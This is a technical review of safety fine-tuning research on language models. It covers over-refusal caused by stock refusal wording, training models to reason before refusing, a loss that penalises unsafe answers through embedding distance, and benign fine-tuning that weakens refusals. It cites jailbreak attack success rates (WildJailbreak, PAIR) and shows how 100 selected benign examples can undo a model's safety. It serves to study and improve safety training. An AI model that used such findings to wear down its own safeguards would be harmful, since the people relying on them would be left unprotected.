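In Llama-3.1-8B, the neutral opening alone undid 27 of the 32 points gained by removing the refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, it undid 11 of 28, so the refusal's meaning seems to matter more there. Rewording the refusal is a worse remedy than leaving it out. Varied refusals helped three models but not Gemma-2-9B, and they made some models less safe. Mistral-7B answered 10% of AdvBench's harmful requests after training on varied refusals, compared with 1% after training on the usual ones, and Gemma-2-9B went from 1% to 6%.

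**Refusals tied to one word.** For the last experiment, the researchers chose the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained five versions of each model, one for each word. The training answers gave only reasons, except that answers to prompts containing that version's word, about 51 of the 256, also began with a refusal. The researchers tested every version on 50 harmless prompts for each word.

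When the refusals were tied to "shoot", Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" prompts, compared with 88% when no answer contained a refusal. Its results on "drug" and "steal" prompts did not change. On "money" prompts, its score dropped from 60% to 36% when the refusals were tied to "money", but it also dropped to 42% when they were tied to any of the other words, so some of the effect evidently spreads beyond the chosen word. Still, in all 20 combinations of model and word, the version with refusals tied to that word had the lowest or joint lowest score on it. The harmful prompts were identical in every version, so this is good evidence that models attach the refusal itself to particular words.

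If a product needs a fixed greeting or sign-off, the developer could put it on the ordinary training answers too, so that it no longer predicts a refusal. These experiments suggest this remedy, but Kim and Kim did not test it.

### Reasoning before refusing

Some developers will want an explicit refusal, since a user who receives only a warning may not realise that the model has declined to help. One compromise is to put the refusal at the end of the response. *Think Before Refusal* develops this idea by having the model first state what the user is asking for.

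The study trained 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 and 2024. In the 200 safety examples, a short reflection on the request came before a standard refusal, while the general answers were unchanged. The loss covered both the reflection and the refusal, so the models learned to write the reflection themselves. For comparison, the study also trained the same models on the same data without the reflections.

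Models trained with reflections refused fewer harmless prompts. Most strikingly, LLaMA-2-70B went from answering 64% of XSTest to 96%. This figure is not comparable with Kim and Kim's 80%, because the two studies used different models and ways of detecting refusals. In a separate test with LLaMA-2-7B, *Think Before Refusal* raised the share of safety examples with reflections from none to all in steps of 10%, and over-refusal fell steadily. When half of the safety examples had reflections, the model gave a muddled answer to the Python question, advising against killing the process and suggesting a restart.

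Every reflection in the training data ended in a refusal, yet the trained model could reflect on a harmless prompt and then answer it. This fits Kim and Kim's explanation, because the model no longer has to choose between refusing and helping at the first token.

*Think Before Refusal* also found that asking a safety-trained model for an explanation first can help. Gemma-7B's chat version answered 52% of the harmless XSTest prompts when asked directly and 68% when told to explain the question step by step before answering, with no increase in harmful answers. Kim and Kim tried a similar instruction, "Let's think step by step", on their fine-tuned models and saw almost no change. Llama-3.1-8B trained on refusals with reasons went from 39% to 41%. A prompt may not be enough to override a response opening that the model has just learned in fine-tuning.

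Reasoning also takes time, which matters for small models on phones and other devices with little computing power. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues tried to limit reasoning to the prompts that need it. They used two stages to train three assistants of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters that already refused most plain harmful requests.

1. A larger model wrote reasoning and a safe answer for 10,000 harmful prompts. It could see a written safety policy for each type of harm, but the training data left the policy out, so the small model had to learn to reason without it.
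2. The researchers gave the original assistant 10,000 disguised harmful requests and selected 1,500 that it had answered harmfully. They trained the model to reason before answering these, and to answer 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones directly.

This training lowered the attack success rate against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 43% to 7% on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. Training on direct refusals to the same harmful prompts lowered it only to 23%. The method also did well against attacks outside WildJailbreak. The success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works, fell from 40% to 2%.

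The second stage mainly saves computation. Without it, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was about the same, at 6.5%, but the model's answers to a set of ordinary multiple-choice questions averaged 272 tokens instead of 31. After the second stage, the model reasoned on 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts, fewer than 1% of the plain harmful prompts and none of the ordinary tasks.

EASE uses about 14,000 training examples, so it is data-efficient only compared with full-scale safety training. Shi and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the ordinary tasks they used contain few such prompts. Their results therefore cannot show whether EASE also keeps over-refusal low, as *Think Before Refusal* does.

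### Reasoning models and a thousand examples

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are trained to write out a long chain of thought before every answer. Training smaller models to imitate that reasoning can make them less safe. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1 gave safe answers to 45% of the prompts in four safety tests, compared with 81% for the ordinary assistant of the same size and family.

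In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) repaired much of this damage with 1,000 examples. They gathered about 530,000 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each prompt along with the relevant safety policy, and it wrote a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o then scored the results on whether they were safe, applied the right rules, and reasoned soundly. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 by removing examples from over-represented sources and types of harm.

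They fine-tuned five of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, released in early 2025. Below, safety is the average percentage of safe responses on the four tests, and reasoning is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and expert knowledge.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
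| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

On average, safety rose by 40 percentage points and reasoning fell by 1.1, but some individual losses were larger. The 14B model scored 5.5 points lower on both the coding test and a test of graduate-level science, though gains elsewhere partly offset this. One of the five reasoning tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by about 0.7 points, and differences as small as 1.1 points for an individual model mean little.

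The quality of the answers mattered more than their number. SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning, raised the 7B model's safety to 71%. A thousand examples written in the STAR-1 style but that GPT-4o scored lower raised it to 84%, and the best thousand raised it to 93%. But SafeChain harmed that model's reasoning less, with an average score of 59.7 compared with 57.4.

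Wang and colleagues also removed the chains of thought and trained on the final answers alone. The 1.5B reasoning model then reached only 54% safety, compared with 90% when the chains were included. The gap was smaller for the 8B model, which reached 90% without the chains and 95% with them. Ordinary assistants were safer when trained on answers alone. Llama-3.1-8B's chat version reached 98% this way and 91% with chains of thought. So it seems best to match the training answers to the way the model already responds. But this comparison measured only safety, and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

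Two of the models trained on STAR-1 over-refused, answering an average of only 69% of the harmless XSTest prompts. To reduce this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the harmful prompts into harmless ones with similar wording and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. Adding 915 of these examples raised the figure to 78%, but average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Models that reason before answering therefore still need training examples of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

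### Having another model write the answers

In all of these studies, a language model wrote at least some of the safe answers. This saves a lot of labour, and a stronger model can supply reasoning that the model being trained could not produce itself. *Think Before Refusal* compared reflections written by GPT-4 with reflections that each base model wrote for itself after seeing five examples, and GPT-4's reduced over-refusal more. In the four models with detailed safety results, training on self-written reflections raised the rate of harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct by 1 to 3 points compared with training without reflections. With GPT-4's reflections, the rate fell in two models, stayed the same in one and rose in one.

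The strongest model is not always the best teacher, though. Shi and colleagues compared several teachers for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Reasoning models taught it better than ordinary assistants, and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model did better than the far larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest that R1's reasoning was too complex for such a small student to imitate. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. It sometimes wrote harmful answers, and its student did worse even after a classifier had removed them. The test used only 250 prompts and one student, so the best teacher size may well differ for other models.

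The student may also copy the writer's habits. For example, the stock apologies that Kim and Kim link to over-refusal came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. One of their models, trained on those apologies, told a user with a cracked pipe that, as an AI language model, it had no physical ability to fix pipes. A filter that checks only whether answers are safe would let such phrases through.

The model also learns the writer's idea of what deserves a refusal. Wang and colleagues based their eight policies on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, so a developer who trains on STAR-1 adopts a version of those rules. The rules may be too strict in some areas and too loose in others for a medical or security product. Before any training run, it is worth comparing a sample of the reasons with the product's own policy and counting how many answers begin with the same few words.

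## Training away from unsafe answers by word similarity

The methods described so far train on safe answers, usually written by a language model that already refuses well. In toxicity-avoiding SFT (TA-SFT), the developer instead pairs each harmful prompt with an unsafe answer and penalises the model for giving that answer a high probability, so no safe answers to harmful prompts are needed. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) introduced the method in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* and tested it on four base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Trained with only 100 unsafe answers among 20,000 ordinary examples, the models gave very few answers that a moderation classifier flagged as harmful.

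Ordinary SFT does not penalize bad answers, and sometimes it makes them more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers from a human preference dataset. The rejected answers became more probable along with the preferred ones, because the model was learning the general style of dialogue that both share.

### Collecting the unsafe answers

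Lu and colleagues built their training data in four steps.

1. They fine-tuned the base model on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca. The resulting model follows instructions, including many harmful ones.
2. They gave this model harmful prompts and recorded its answers. According to Lu and colleagues' conference slides, the prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data.
3. They ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation API, a classifier that flags hateful, violent, sexual and similar text, and kept 1,000 that it judged harmful.
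4. They mixed these 1,000 pairs with 20,000 random examples from Alpaca.

They then trained the original base model on the mixture. It learned to imitate the ordinary answers and avoid the unsafe ones.

This procedure doesn't require a stronger, safer model to write answers, but it relies on what the company that built the classifier judged to be unsafe. Lu and colleagues think existing preference data would not have worked as well, because a rejected answer may be safe and just less good than its rival. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025), which trains on both safe and toxic answers, also criticizes preference pairs because the two answers often differ little in how safe they are.

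### Measuring distance from an unsafe word

At each position in an unsafe answer, TA-SFT compares the model's next-token probabilities with the token that actually comes next, using the earth mover distance (EMD). If one distribution is a set of piles of earth and the other a set of holes, the EMD is the lowest total cost of filling the holes, where moving a load costs its size times the distance it travels. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a vocabulary $V$,

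$$\text{EMD}(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{x,\,y} d(x,y)\,\gamma(x,y),$$

where $\gamma(x,y)$ is the amount of probability moved from token $x$ to token $y$. The amounts leaving each token must add up to its probability under $P$, and the amounts arriving must add up to its probability under $Q$.

For the distance $d$, Lu and colleagues use 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two token embeddings. Moving probability between tokens whose embeddings point the same way costs nothing, and moving it between perpendicular ones costs 1. If $\hat{e}_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, scaled to length 1, then

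$$d(x,y) = 1 - \hat{e}_x \cdot \hat{e}_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{e}_x - \hat{e}_y \rVert^2.$$

Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) had already used this distance in *EMO* for the opposite purpose, to pull a model towards human-written text. They objected that the usual training loss treats every token except the correct one as equally wrong, even though "happy" may do nearly as well as "glad". TA-SFT applies the same reasoning to unsafe text. If a word appears in an unsafe answer, its close synonyms are probably unsafe in that position too.

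Finding the cheapest way to move probability between two arbitrary distributions is slow when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so both methods train on an approximation. Ren and colleagues want the distance to shrink, so they minimise an upper bound on it. Lu and colleagues want it to grow, so they need a lower bound, and they prove that

$$\text{EMD}(P,Q) \ge \frac{1}{2|V|^2} \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2,$$

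where $\mu_P$ is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities under $P$, and $\mu_Q$ is the same average under $Q$. In training, $P$ puts all its probability on a single token, the next one in the unsafe answer. (Such a distribution is called one-hot.) Its average is therefore just that token's embedding, $\hat{e}_u$. Writing $\mu$ for the model's mean predicted embedding, $\sum_w Q(w)\hat{e}_w$, and dropping the constant, the loss for $N$ unsafe answers is

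$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EMD}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \lVert \hat{e}_{u_{i,t}} - \mu_{i,t} \rVert^2,$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss pushes the model's prediction away from the unsafe token. The full training loss adds this to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{ordinary examples}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{EMD}}(\text{unsafe examples}).$$

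The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model should avoid unsafe text relative to imitating ordinary answers.

A cruder method would be to reverse the sign of the SFT loss on the unsafe answers. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a model could keep lowering that loss by making a few unsafe tokens ever less likely, to the detriment of everything else. The squared distance between $\hat{e}_u$ and $\mu$ can't exceed 4, which limits how much the model can lower the loss at any one position. The model also can't increase the distance by changing the embeddings, because Lu and colleagues kept them fixed and trained only low-rank adapters in the attention layers.

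### A rival penalty that ignores similarity

To test whether word similarity matters, Lu and colleagues also built a penalty that leaves it out, called NLCL, for "negative log of complementary likelihood". They started from ORPO, which trains on pairs of answers by comparing their odds. The odds of an answer $y$ are $Q(y \mid p)/(1-Q(y \mid p))$, where $Q(y \mid p)$ is its probability given the prompt $p$. With no preferred answer available, they set the preferred answer's odds to 1, which reduces ORPO's comparison term to

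$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLCL}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 - Q(y_i \mid p_i)\big).$$

This loss is near zero when the unsafe answer is unlikely and grows as it becomes more likely. It replaces $\mathcal{L}_{\text{EMD}}$ in the combined loss, with its own value of $\lambda$.

A vocabulary of three tokens shows how the two penalties differ. Suppose the unsafe answer continues with token $a$, whose embedding is (1, 0). Token $b$ is a near-synonym at (0.8, 0.6), and token $c$ is unrelated, at (0, 1). In the first case, the model gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so it will probably generate $b$, which has almost the same unsafe meaning as $a$. In the second case, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so it will probably generate the unrelated token $c$.

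| | Mostly the near-synonym | Mostly the unrelated token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted embedding $\mu$ | (0.74, 0.58) | (0.18, 0.86) |
| Likelihood penalty, $-\log(1-0.1)$ | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Exact EMD from $a$ | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Squared distance used in training | 0.404 | 1.412 |

The likelihood penalty depends only on the probability of $a$, so it is the same in both cases. The second case is much further from the unsafe answer under both distance measures.

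The difference also affects what the model learns next. The table below shows the direction and size of each penalty's push on the raw scores behind the probabilities when the model starts from the first case. The sizes are comparable only within a column, since $\lambda$ rescales each penalty.

| Token | Likelihood penalty | Exact EMD | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, unsafe | −0.100 | −0.026 | −0.081 |
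| $b$, near-synonym | +0.089 | −0.048 | −0.006 |
| $c$, unrelated | +0.011 | +0.074 | +0.087 |

The likelihood penalty lowers the score of $a$ and raises the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already have. Most of the benefit goes to $b$, so the model learns to prefer the synonym. Exact EMD pushes $b$ down harder than $a$. The squared distance, which Lu and colleagues used for training, leaves $b$ almost unchanged and favours $c$. It avoids the worst fault of the likelihood penalty, but in this example it does much less against the synonym than exact EMD would.

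### The exact distance is as cheap as the bound

Because the unsafe target is a single token, the approximation turns out to be unnecessary. Lu and colleagues don't make this point, but it follows in a line or two. When $P$ puts all its probability on token $u$, there is only one way to move it: each token $w$ must receive $Q(w)$ from $u$. With nothing left to minimise,

$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{w \in V} Q(w)\,(1 - \hat{e}_u \cdot \hat{e}_w) = 1 - \hat{e}_u \cdot \mu.$$

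The exact distance is 1 minus the dot product of the target embedding and the mean predicted embedding. In the first case above, that is 1 − 0.74, or 0.26. It uses the same $\mu$ as the published loss and takes no more computation. Ren and colleagues' upper bound has the same form, so it is also exact for a one-hot target.

The published lower bound is also far looser than it needs to be. The mean of a squared length is never smaller than the squared length of the mean, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. For any way of moving probability from $P$ to $Q$, the average cost therefore satisfies

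$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{e}_x - \hat{e}_y \rVert^2\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat{e}_x - \hat{e}_y] \big\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2.$$

The constant is 1/2, whereas the published bound has $1/(2|V|^2)$. For LLaMA 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the published constant is about a billion times smaller. Since the squared distance is at most 4, the published lower bound on the EMD never exceeds roughly $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

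None of this makes the experiments invalid, because Lu and colleagues dropped the constant and then tuned $\lambda$. It does clarify what they trained. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert \hat{e}_u - \mu \rVert^2 = 2\,\text{EMD} - \big(1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2\big).$$

The term in brackets is small when the model's probable tokens all point in a similar direction and larger when they are spread out. So the published loss rewards both distance from the unsafe token and concentrated predictions. Training on $1 - \hat{e}_u \cdot \mu$ directly would remove the second effect. We don't know whether that would give a better model, but it would be easy to test.

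Either version of the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token whose embedding is least similar to the unsafe one. That token doesn't have to begin a refusal, or even make sense. Lu and colleagues rely on the ordinary examples to keep the answers meaningful, but those examples contain no harmful prompts. Similar embeddings also don't guarantee similar meaning. For example, "legal" and "illegal" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings may well be close, and penalizing one could discourage a useful warning that contains the other.

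### Results with fewer unsafe answers

Lu and colleagues tested their models on four sets of harmful prompts, mostly taken from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment, and counted the answers that the moderation API flagged. They compared TA-SFT with NLCL and with Safety-Tuned LLaMAs training, for which they replaced the unsafe answers in the training data with safe ones. With 100 examples, LLaMA 7B gave 5 harmful answers to 518 prompts after TA-SFT, 55 after NLCL and 80 after Safety-Tuned LLaMAs training.

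The table shows the total number of flagged answers across the four sets for each model, including the two newer models in Lu and colleagues' appendix. Each cell lists the totals for TA-SFT, NLCL and Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, in that order.

| Base model | 100 examples | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 5 / 55 / 80 | 4 / 12 / 50 | 1 / 13 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 14 |
| LLaMA 13B | 6 / 74 / 75 | 3 / 1 / 16 | 1 / 2 / 9 | 3 / 2 / 5 |
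| Mistral 7B | 5 / 62 / 78 | 7 / 9 / 15 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 / 16 / 88 | 8 / 8 / 27 | 9 / 10 / 9 | 4 / 0 / 1 |

TA-SFT has a large advantage over training on safe answers alone at 100 examples in all four models, and a smaller one at 300. By 500 examples, the advantage has disappeared in Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At 100 examples, TA-SFT also has a large advantage over NLCL in three models, but the two differ by only six answers in Llama-3.1-8B, the newest model. From 300 examples upwards, the two penalties perform about equally in every model except LLaMA 7B. The comparison with NLCL is the one that bears on word similarity, so the evidence that word similarity helps comes mainly from the older models and from training on 100 examples.

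Most of the difference also comes from one kind of prompt. After Safety-Tuned LLaMAs training with 100 examples, LLaMA 7B gave 80 harmful answers, 70 of them on I-CoNa, Bianchi and colleagues' set of 178 instructions to write or justify hate speech. That is a failure rate of 39%, compared with 24% for NLCL and 3% for TA-SFT. On the other three sets combined, the model gave 10 harmful answers after Safety-Tuned LLaMAs training, 13 after NLCL and none after TA-SFT. This second comparison is more relevant to a developer whose main concern is fraud or weapons.

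### Fewer examples, heavier weights

Lu and colleagues changed the penalty weight $\lambda$ as they removed data. For LLaMA 7B, $\lambda$ rose from 0.83 with 1,000 unsafe answers to 9.00 with 100, so each remaining answer counted about eleven times as much.

| Unsafe answers | $\lambda$ for TA-SFT | $\lambda$ × number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 830 |
| 500 | 1.70 | 850 |
| 300 | 4.00 | 1,200 |
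| 100 | 9.00 | 900 |

The last column roughly measures the total penalty in one pass through the data. This measure is fair if the training code computed the loss separately for each group of three examples the processor handled at once, as such code usually does, because a group that small rarely contains more than one unsafe answer. By this measure, cutting the unsafe data by 90% left the total penalty about the same. The smaller dataset saves the work of collecting unsafe answers, but it does not show that a smaller total penalty would be enough.

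Safety-Tuned LLaMAs uses no such weight in training, so cutting its safe answers from 1,000 to 100 reduced the total push towards safe behaviour by about 90%. A fairer comparison would repeat the 100 safe examples or weight them more heavily. Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that this would help, since 256 safe answers with a much larger total weight in training almost eliminated Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers to plain requests. The large gap at 100 examples may therefore reflect the weighting as much as the choice between safe and unsafe answers.

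How Lu and colleagues chose the weights is another reason for caution. For each combination of model, penalty and number of examples, they used a grid search, trying a series of values and keeping the best. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for this search. If they used the test prompts, the lowest counts are partly due to choosing the setting that happened to score best on them. A developer repeating the method should choose $\lambda$ on one set of harmful and harmless prompts and report results on another.

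NLCL was tuned with the same search, with weights for LLaMA 7B rising from 3.8 to 20, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain why it did worse. But NLCL and TA-SFT differ in more than word similarity. In ORPO, Hong and colleagues define the log-probability of an answer as an average over its tokens. Lu and colleagues say that NLCL follows ORPO, but their formula for it uses the probability of the whole answer, and they don't mention an average.

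The difference is large for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the penalty is almost zero before training starts. With averaging, the answer is treated as having a probability of 0.5, and the penalty is 0.693. The code probably used the average, since NLCL did make models safer. The EMD loss instead sums its penalty over all tokens, so a 200-token answer can count twice as much as a 100-token one.

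The two penalties thus differ in how they treat length as well as similarity. A better control would penalise the probability of each unsafe token separately and add up the results, without using embeddings. Hong and colleagues describe earlier "unlikelihood" penalties of this kind, which discourage a model from repeating itself. If such a penalty did as well as TA-SFT with 100 examples, word similarity would not be the reason TA-SFT needs fewer examples.

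### What the moderation classifier can miss

The same moderation API selected the unsafe training answers and scored the test results. TA-SFT therefore trained models to avoid the kind of text that the API flags, and the test measured how often the API flagged their text. This overlap favours TA-SFT over training on safe answers, but not over NLCL, which used the same unsafe answers.

A second problem is that the API's categories, as Bianchi and colleagues describe them, centre on hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A calm, accurate guide to tax fraud might fit none of these. This could explain why so many of the flagged answers came from the hate-speech prompts, and why even the weakest training led to so few flagged answers on other prompts. With 100 safe answers in the training data, only 4 of LLaMA 7B's answers to the malicious instructions were flagged, although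 harmfulness scores in the original experiment had only begun to fall at that number. Bianchi and colleagues also used the API, after trying several alternatives, but warned that it gives only an approximate measure.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a Llama model complied with more harmful requests as it was fine-tuned further on ordinary instructions. The average toxicity of its answers, measured by a different classifier, barely changed, so a toxicity classifier alone would have missed most of the decline in safety.

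Lu and colleagues also scored harmfulness with a second automatic scorer, a DeBERTa model. Its scores fell with both penalties, so the result is less likely to be specific to the moderation API. But answers that were mostly safe still averaged about 0.3, so Lu and colleagues didn't use this model to count harmful answers. In a jailbreak test judged by GPT-4o, TA-SFT was clearly better than Safety-Tuned LLaMAs with 1,000 examples but only slightly better with 100.

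**Very different answers can also receive the same safe score.** TA-SFT teaches a model what to avoid but not what to say instead. A model asked for a bomb recipe could refuse clearly, change the subject or write nonsense, and a moderation classifier could pass all three. Only the clear refusal is much use to the person asking, who may need to be told that the request is dangerous. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the safe answers were of each kind.

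Some of the models' answers were evidently refusals, since the models also began to refuse harmless prompts. The refusals can't have come from the unsafe training answers, but base models already refuse some harmful requests, and the penalty may have made those refusals more likely. A developer can check how many answers are refusals by reading 50 or 100 answers to harmful prompts and sorting them by hand.

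### Answer quality and the KTO comparison

TA-SFT did not visibly worsen answers to ordinary prompts. Lu and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, and had GPT-4o mini choose between each trained model's answer and an older OpenAI model's answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's answer. The SFT column gives results for the same base model trained only on the 20,000 ordinary examples.

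| Base model | SFT | KTO | NLCL | TA-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 56.1 | 35.5 | 54.5 | 57.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 62.0 | 50.9 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 64.9 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.1 | 61.5 | 69.6 | 73.4 |

With 805 prompts, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about three points, so the small lead of TA-SFT over plain SFT does not show a real difference. Accuracy on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, was also within half a point of plain SFT for all four models. These results appear to come from the models trained with 1,000 unsafe answers and a low $\lambda$. Lu and colleagues give no quality scores for the versions with 100 unsafe answers, where the much heavier penalty on each answer might have reduced quality more.

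KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, is a preference method that needs only one answer per prompt, labelled desirable or undesirable. *LASA* (2026) describes a loss of this type, which compares the answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under a frozen reference model, subtracts a baseline, and passes the result through the logistic function. Lu and colleagues labelled the ordinary answers desirable and the unsafe ones undesirable. KTO left the models much less safe than either penalty did, and it produced the worst general answers.

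Lu and colleagues blame the reference model, which was the base model without any fine-tuning. Since the base model answers badly, KTO could count mediocre answers as an improvement. That explanation is plausible, but it means the test put KTO at a disadvantage. Developers normally run preference methods after SFT, and Hong and colleagues cite earlier findings that SFT is crucial for good results from these methods. A stronger baseline would be to fine-tune the model on Alpaca, use the result as the reference, and then apply KTO. The existing comparison shows that KTO is a poor replacement for SFT on a base model, but not whether it would work well as a second stage.

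### Over-refusal without refusals in the data

TA-SFT is an unusual test of what causes over-refusal, because no harmful prompt in its training data is paired with a refusal. If refusals in the data were the only cause, TA-SFT models should answer harmless prompts that sound harmful. Lu and colleagues measured this with the full XSTest set, which has 250 such prompts and 200 harmful ones. They tested models at several stages of training with TA-SFT, NLCL and Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, and plotted over-refusal against safety.

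Early in training, the models trained with either penalty refused few harmless prompts but were not yet very safe. As they became safer, they refused more harmless prompts. The trade-off was roughly the same for all three methods, so at a given level of safety, a model trained on unsafe answers refused about as many harmless prompts as one trained on refusals. Lu and colleagues conclude that safe responses in the training data are not "the reason for over-alignment".

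Kim and Kim's wording experiments seem to conflict with that finding, since their models answered far more harmless prompts when the training answers kept the reasons but dropped the refusal. The two findings are compatible if over-refusal can arise without refusals in the training answers, but refusals can increase it. Kim and Kim's results fit this reading, because Llama-3.1-8B still failed to answer 29% of the harmless XSTest prompts properly after training without refusals.

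Another possible cause is that neither TA-SFT nor Safety-Tuned LLaMAs includes many harmless prompts with alarming words, so a model can do well in training by treating those words as a sign of harm. With Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, the model learns to apologize when it sees them, while with TA-SFT it learns to move away from the helpful answer it would otherwise have given, which may have the same effect on a question about killing a Python process.

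This doesn't fully explain why the curves coincide. If stock refusals make over-refusal worse, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs should have had the worse curve. The difference may be that Kim and Kim kept an explanation of what was wrong with the request, while TA-SFT removed the explanation along with the refusal. TA-SFT therefore lost the part of the answer that best helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

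The share of safety examples may also matter. They made up at most about 5% of Lu and colleagues' mixtures but 20% of Kim and Kim's, and a repeated refusal may have less effect at the lower share. No one has yet compared unsafe answers, refusals and reasons on the same model with the same prompts and judge. For now, a developer who wants fewer needless refusals has better evidence for rewriting the safe answers than for switching to TA-SFT.

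### The failed attempt to add harmless look-alikes

Lu and colleagues suspected that their models were reacting to toxic words, so they extracted such words from their 1,000 harmful prompts and generated five harmless prompts for each word, or 3,335 in all. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that they describe as lacking safety training, wrote helpful answers to the harmless prompts. The researchers added these pairs to the training data for LLaMA 7B as examples to imitate.

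With either penalty, the models trained with the look-alikes still had higher harmfulness scores than those trained without them. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ to compensate, the model began to answer in languages other than English, which had not happened before. They do not report whether the remedy reduced over-refusal, which was its purpose.

They suggest that the AI-written prompts and answers degraded the model's language, in line with earlier work on models trained on AI-generated text. But a language model also wrote the Alpaca answers, which make up the rest of the training data, and those didn't cause this problem. The higher $\lambda$ is at least as likely a cause. The unsafe answers consist mostly of ordinary English words, so a strong enough penalty discourages ordinary English after a harmful prompt, and the model may switch to another language. The embedding distance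 can't be the whole explanation, because NLCL, which doesn't use embeddings, had the same problem.

The look-alikes may also conflict with TA-SFT in particular. They teach the model to give full, helpful answers to prompts that contain an alarming word, and they outnumbered the unsafe examples by more than three to one. On truly harmful prompts, only the penalty for unsafe answers counteracts this training, because the model sees no examples of good answers. When Wang and colleagues added similar look-alikes to STAR-1, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, their models lost only a few points of safety, and they did not report a collapse in language.

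Two further runs would help separate these explanations. One would raise $\lambda$ by the same amount without the look-alikes, to see whether the penalty alone makes the model stop writing in English. The other would keep the look-alikes and add a few dozen safe answers that explain what is wrong with the harmful requests, so that the model has answers to imitate as well as answers to avoid.

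## Screening ordinary training data by similarity

When Lu and colleagues added harmless prompts with helpful answers to their training data, their models became less safe. Ordinary instruction data can also make an aligned model less safe. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of plain harmful requests, rose from 11% to 62%. When they used 10,000 examples from Dolly, a similar dataset, instead, it rose to just over 80%.

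A small part of the data may cause much of this damage. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues selected 100 benign examples that would change a model's weights in much the same way as harmful examples. Fine-tuning on those 100 raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. If a developer can find such examples before training, removing them may protect the model without any new safety data.

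### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-3-8B's chat version. They measured one direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another that separates compliant answers from refusals. After fine-tuning on benign data, the representations of harmful and harmless prompts were still clearly separate, but those of harmful prompts had moved towards compliance. The model apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more likely to answer them. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not test whether reversing the shift would restore the refusals.

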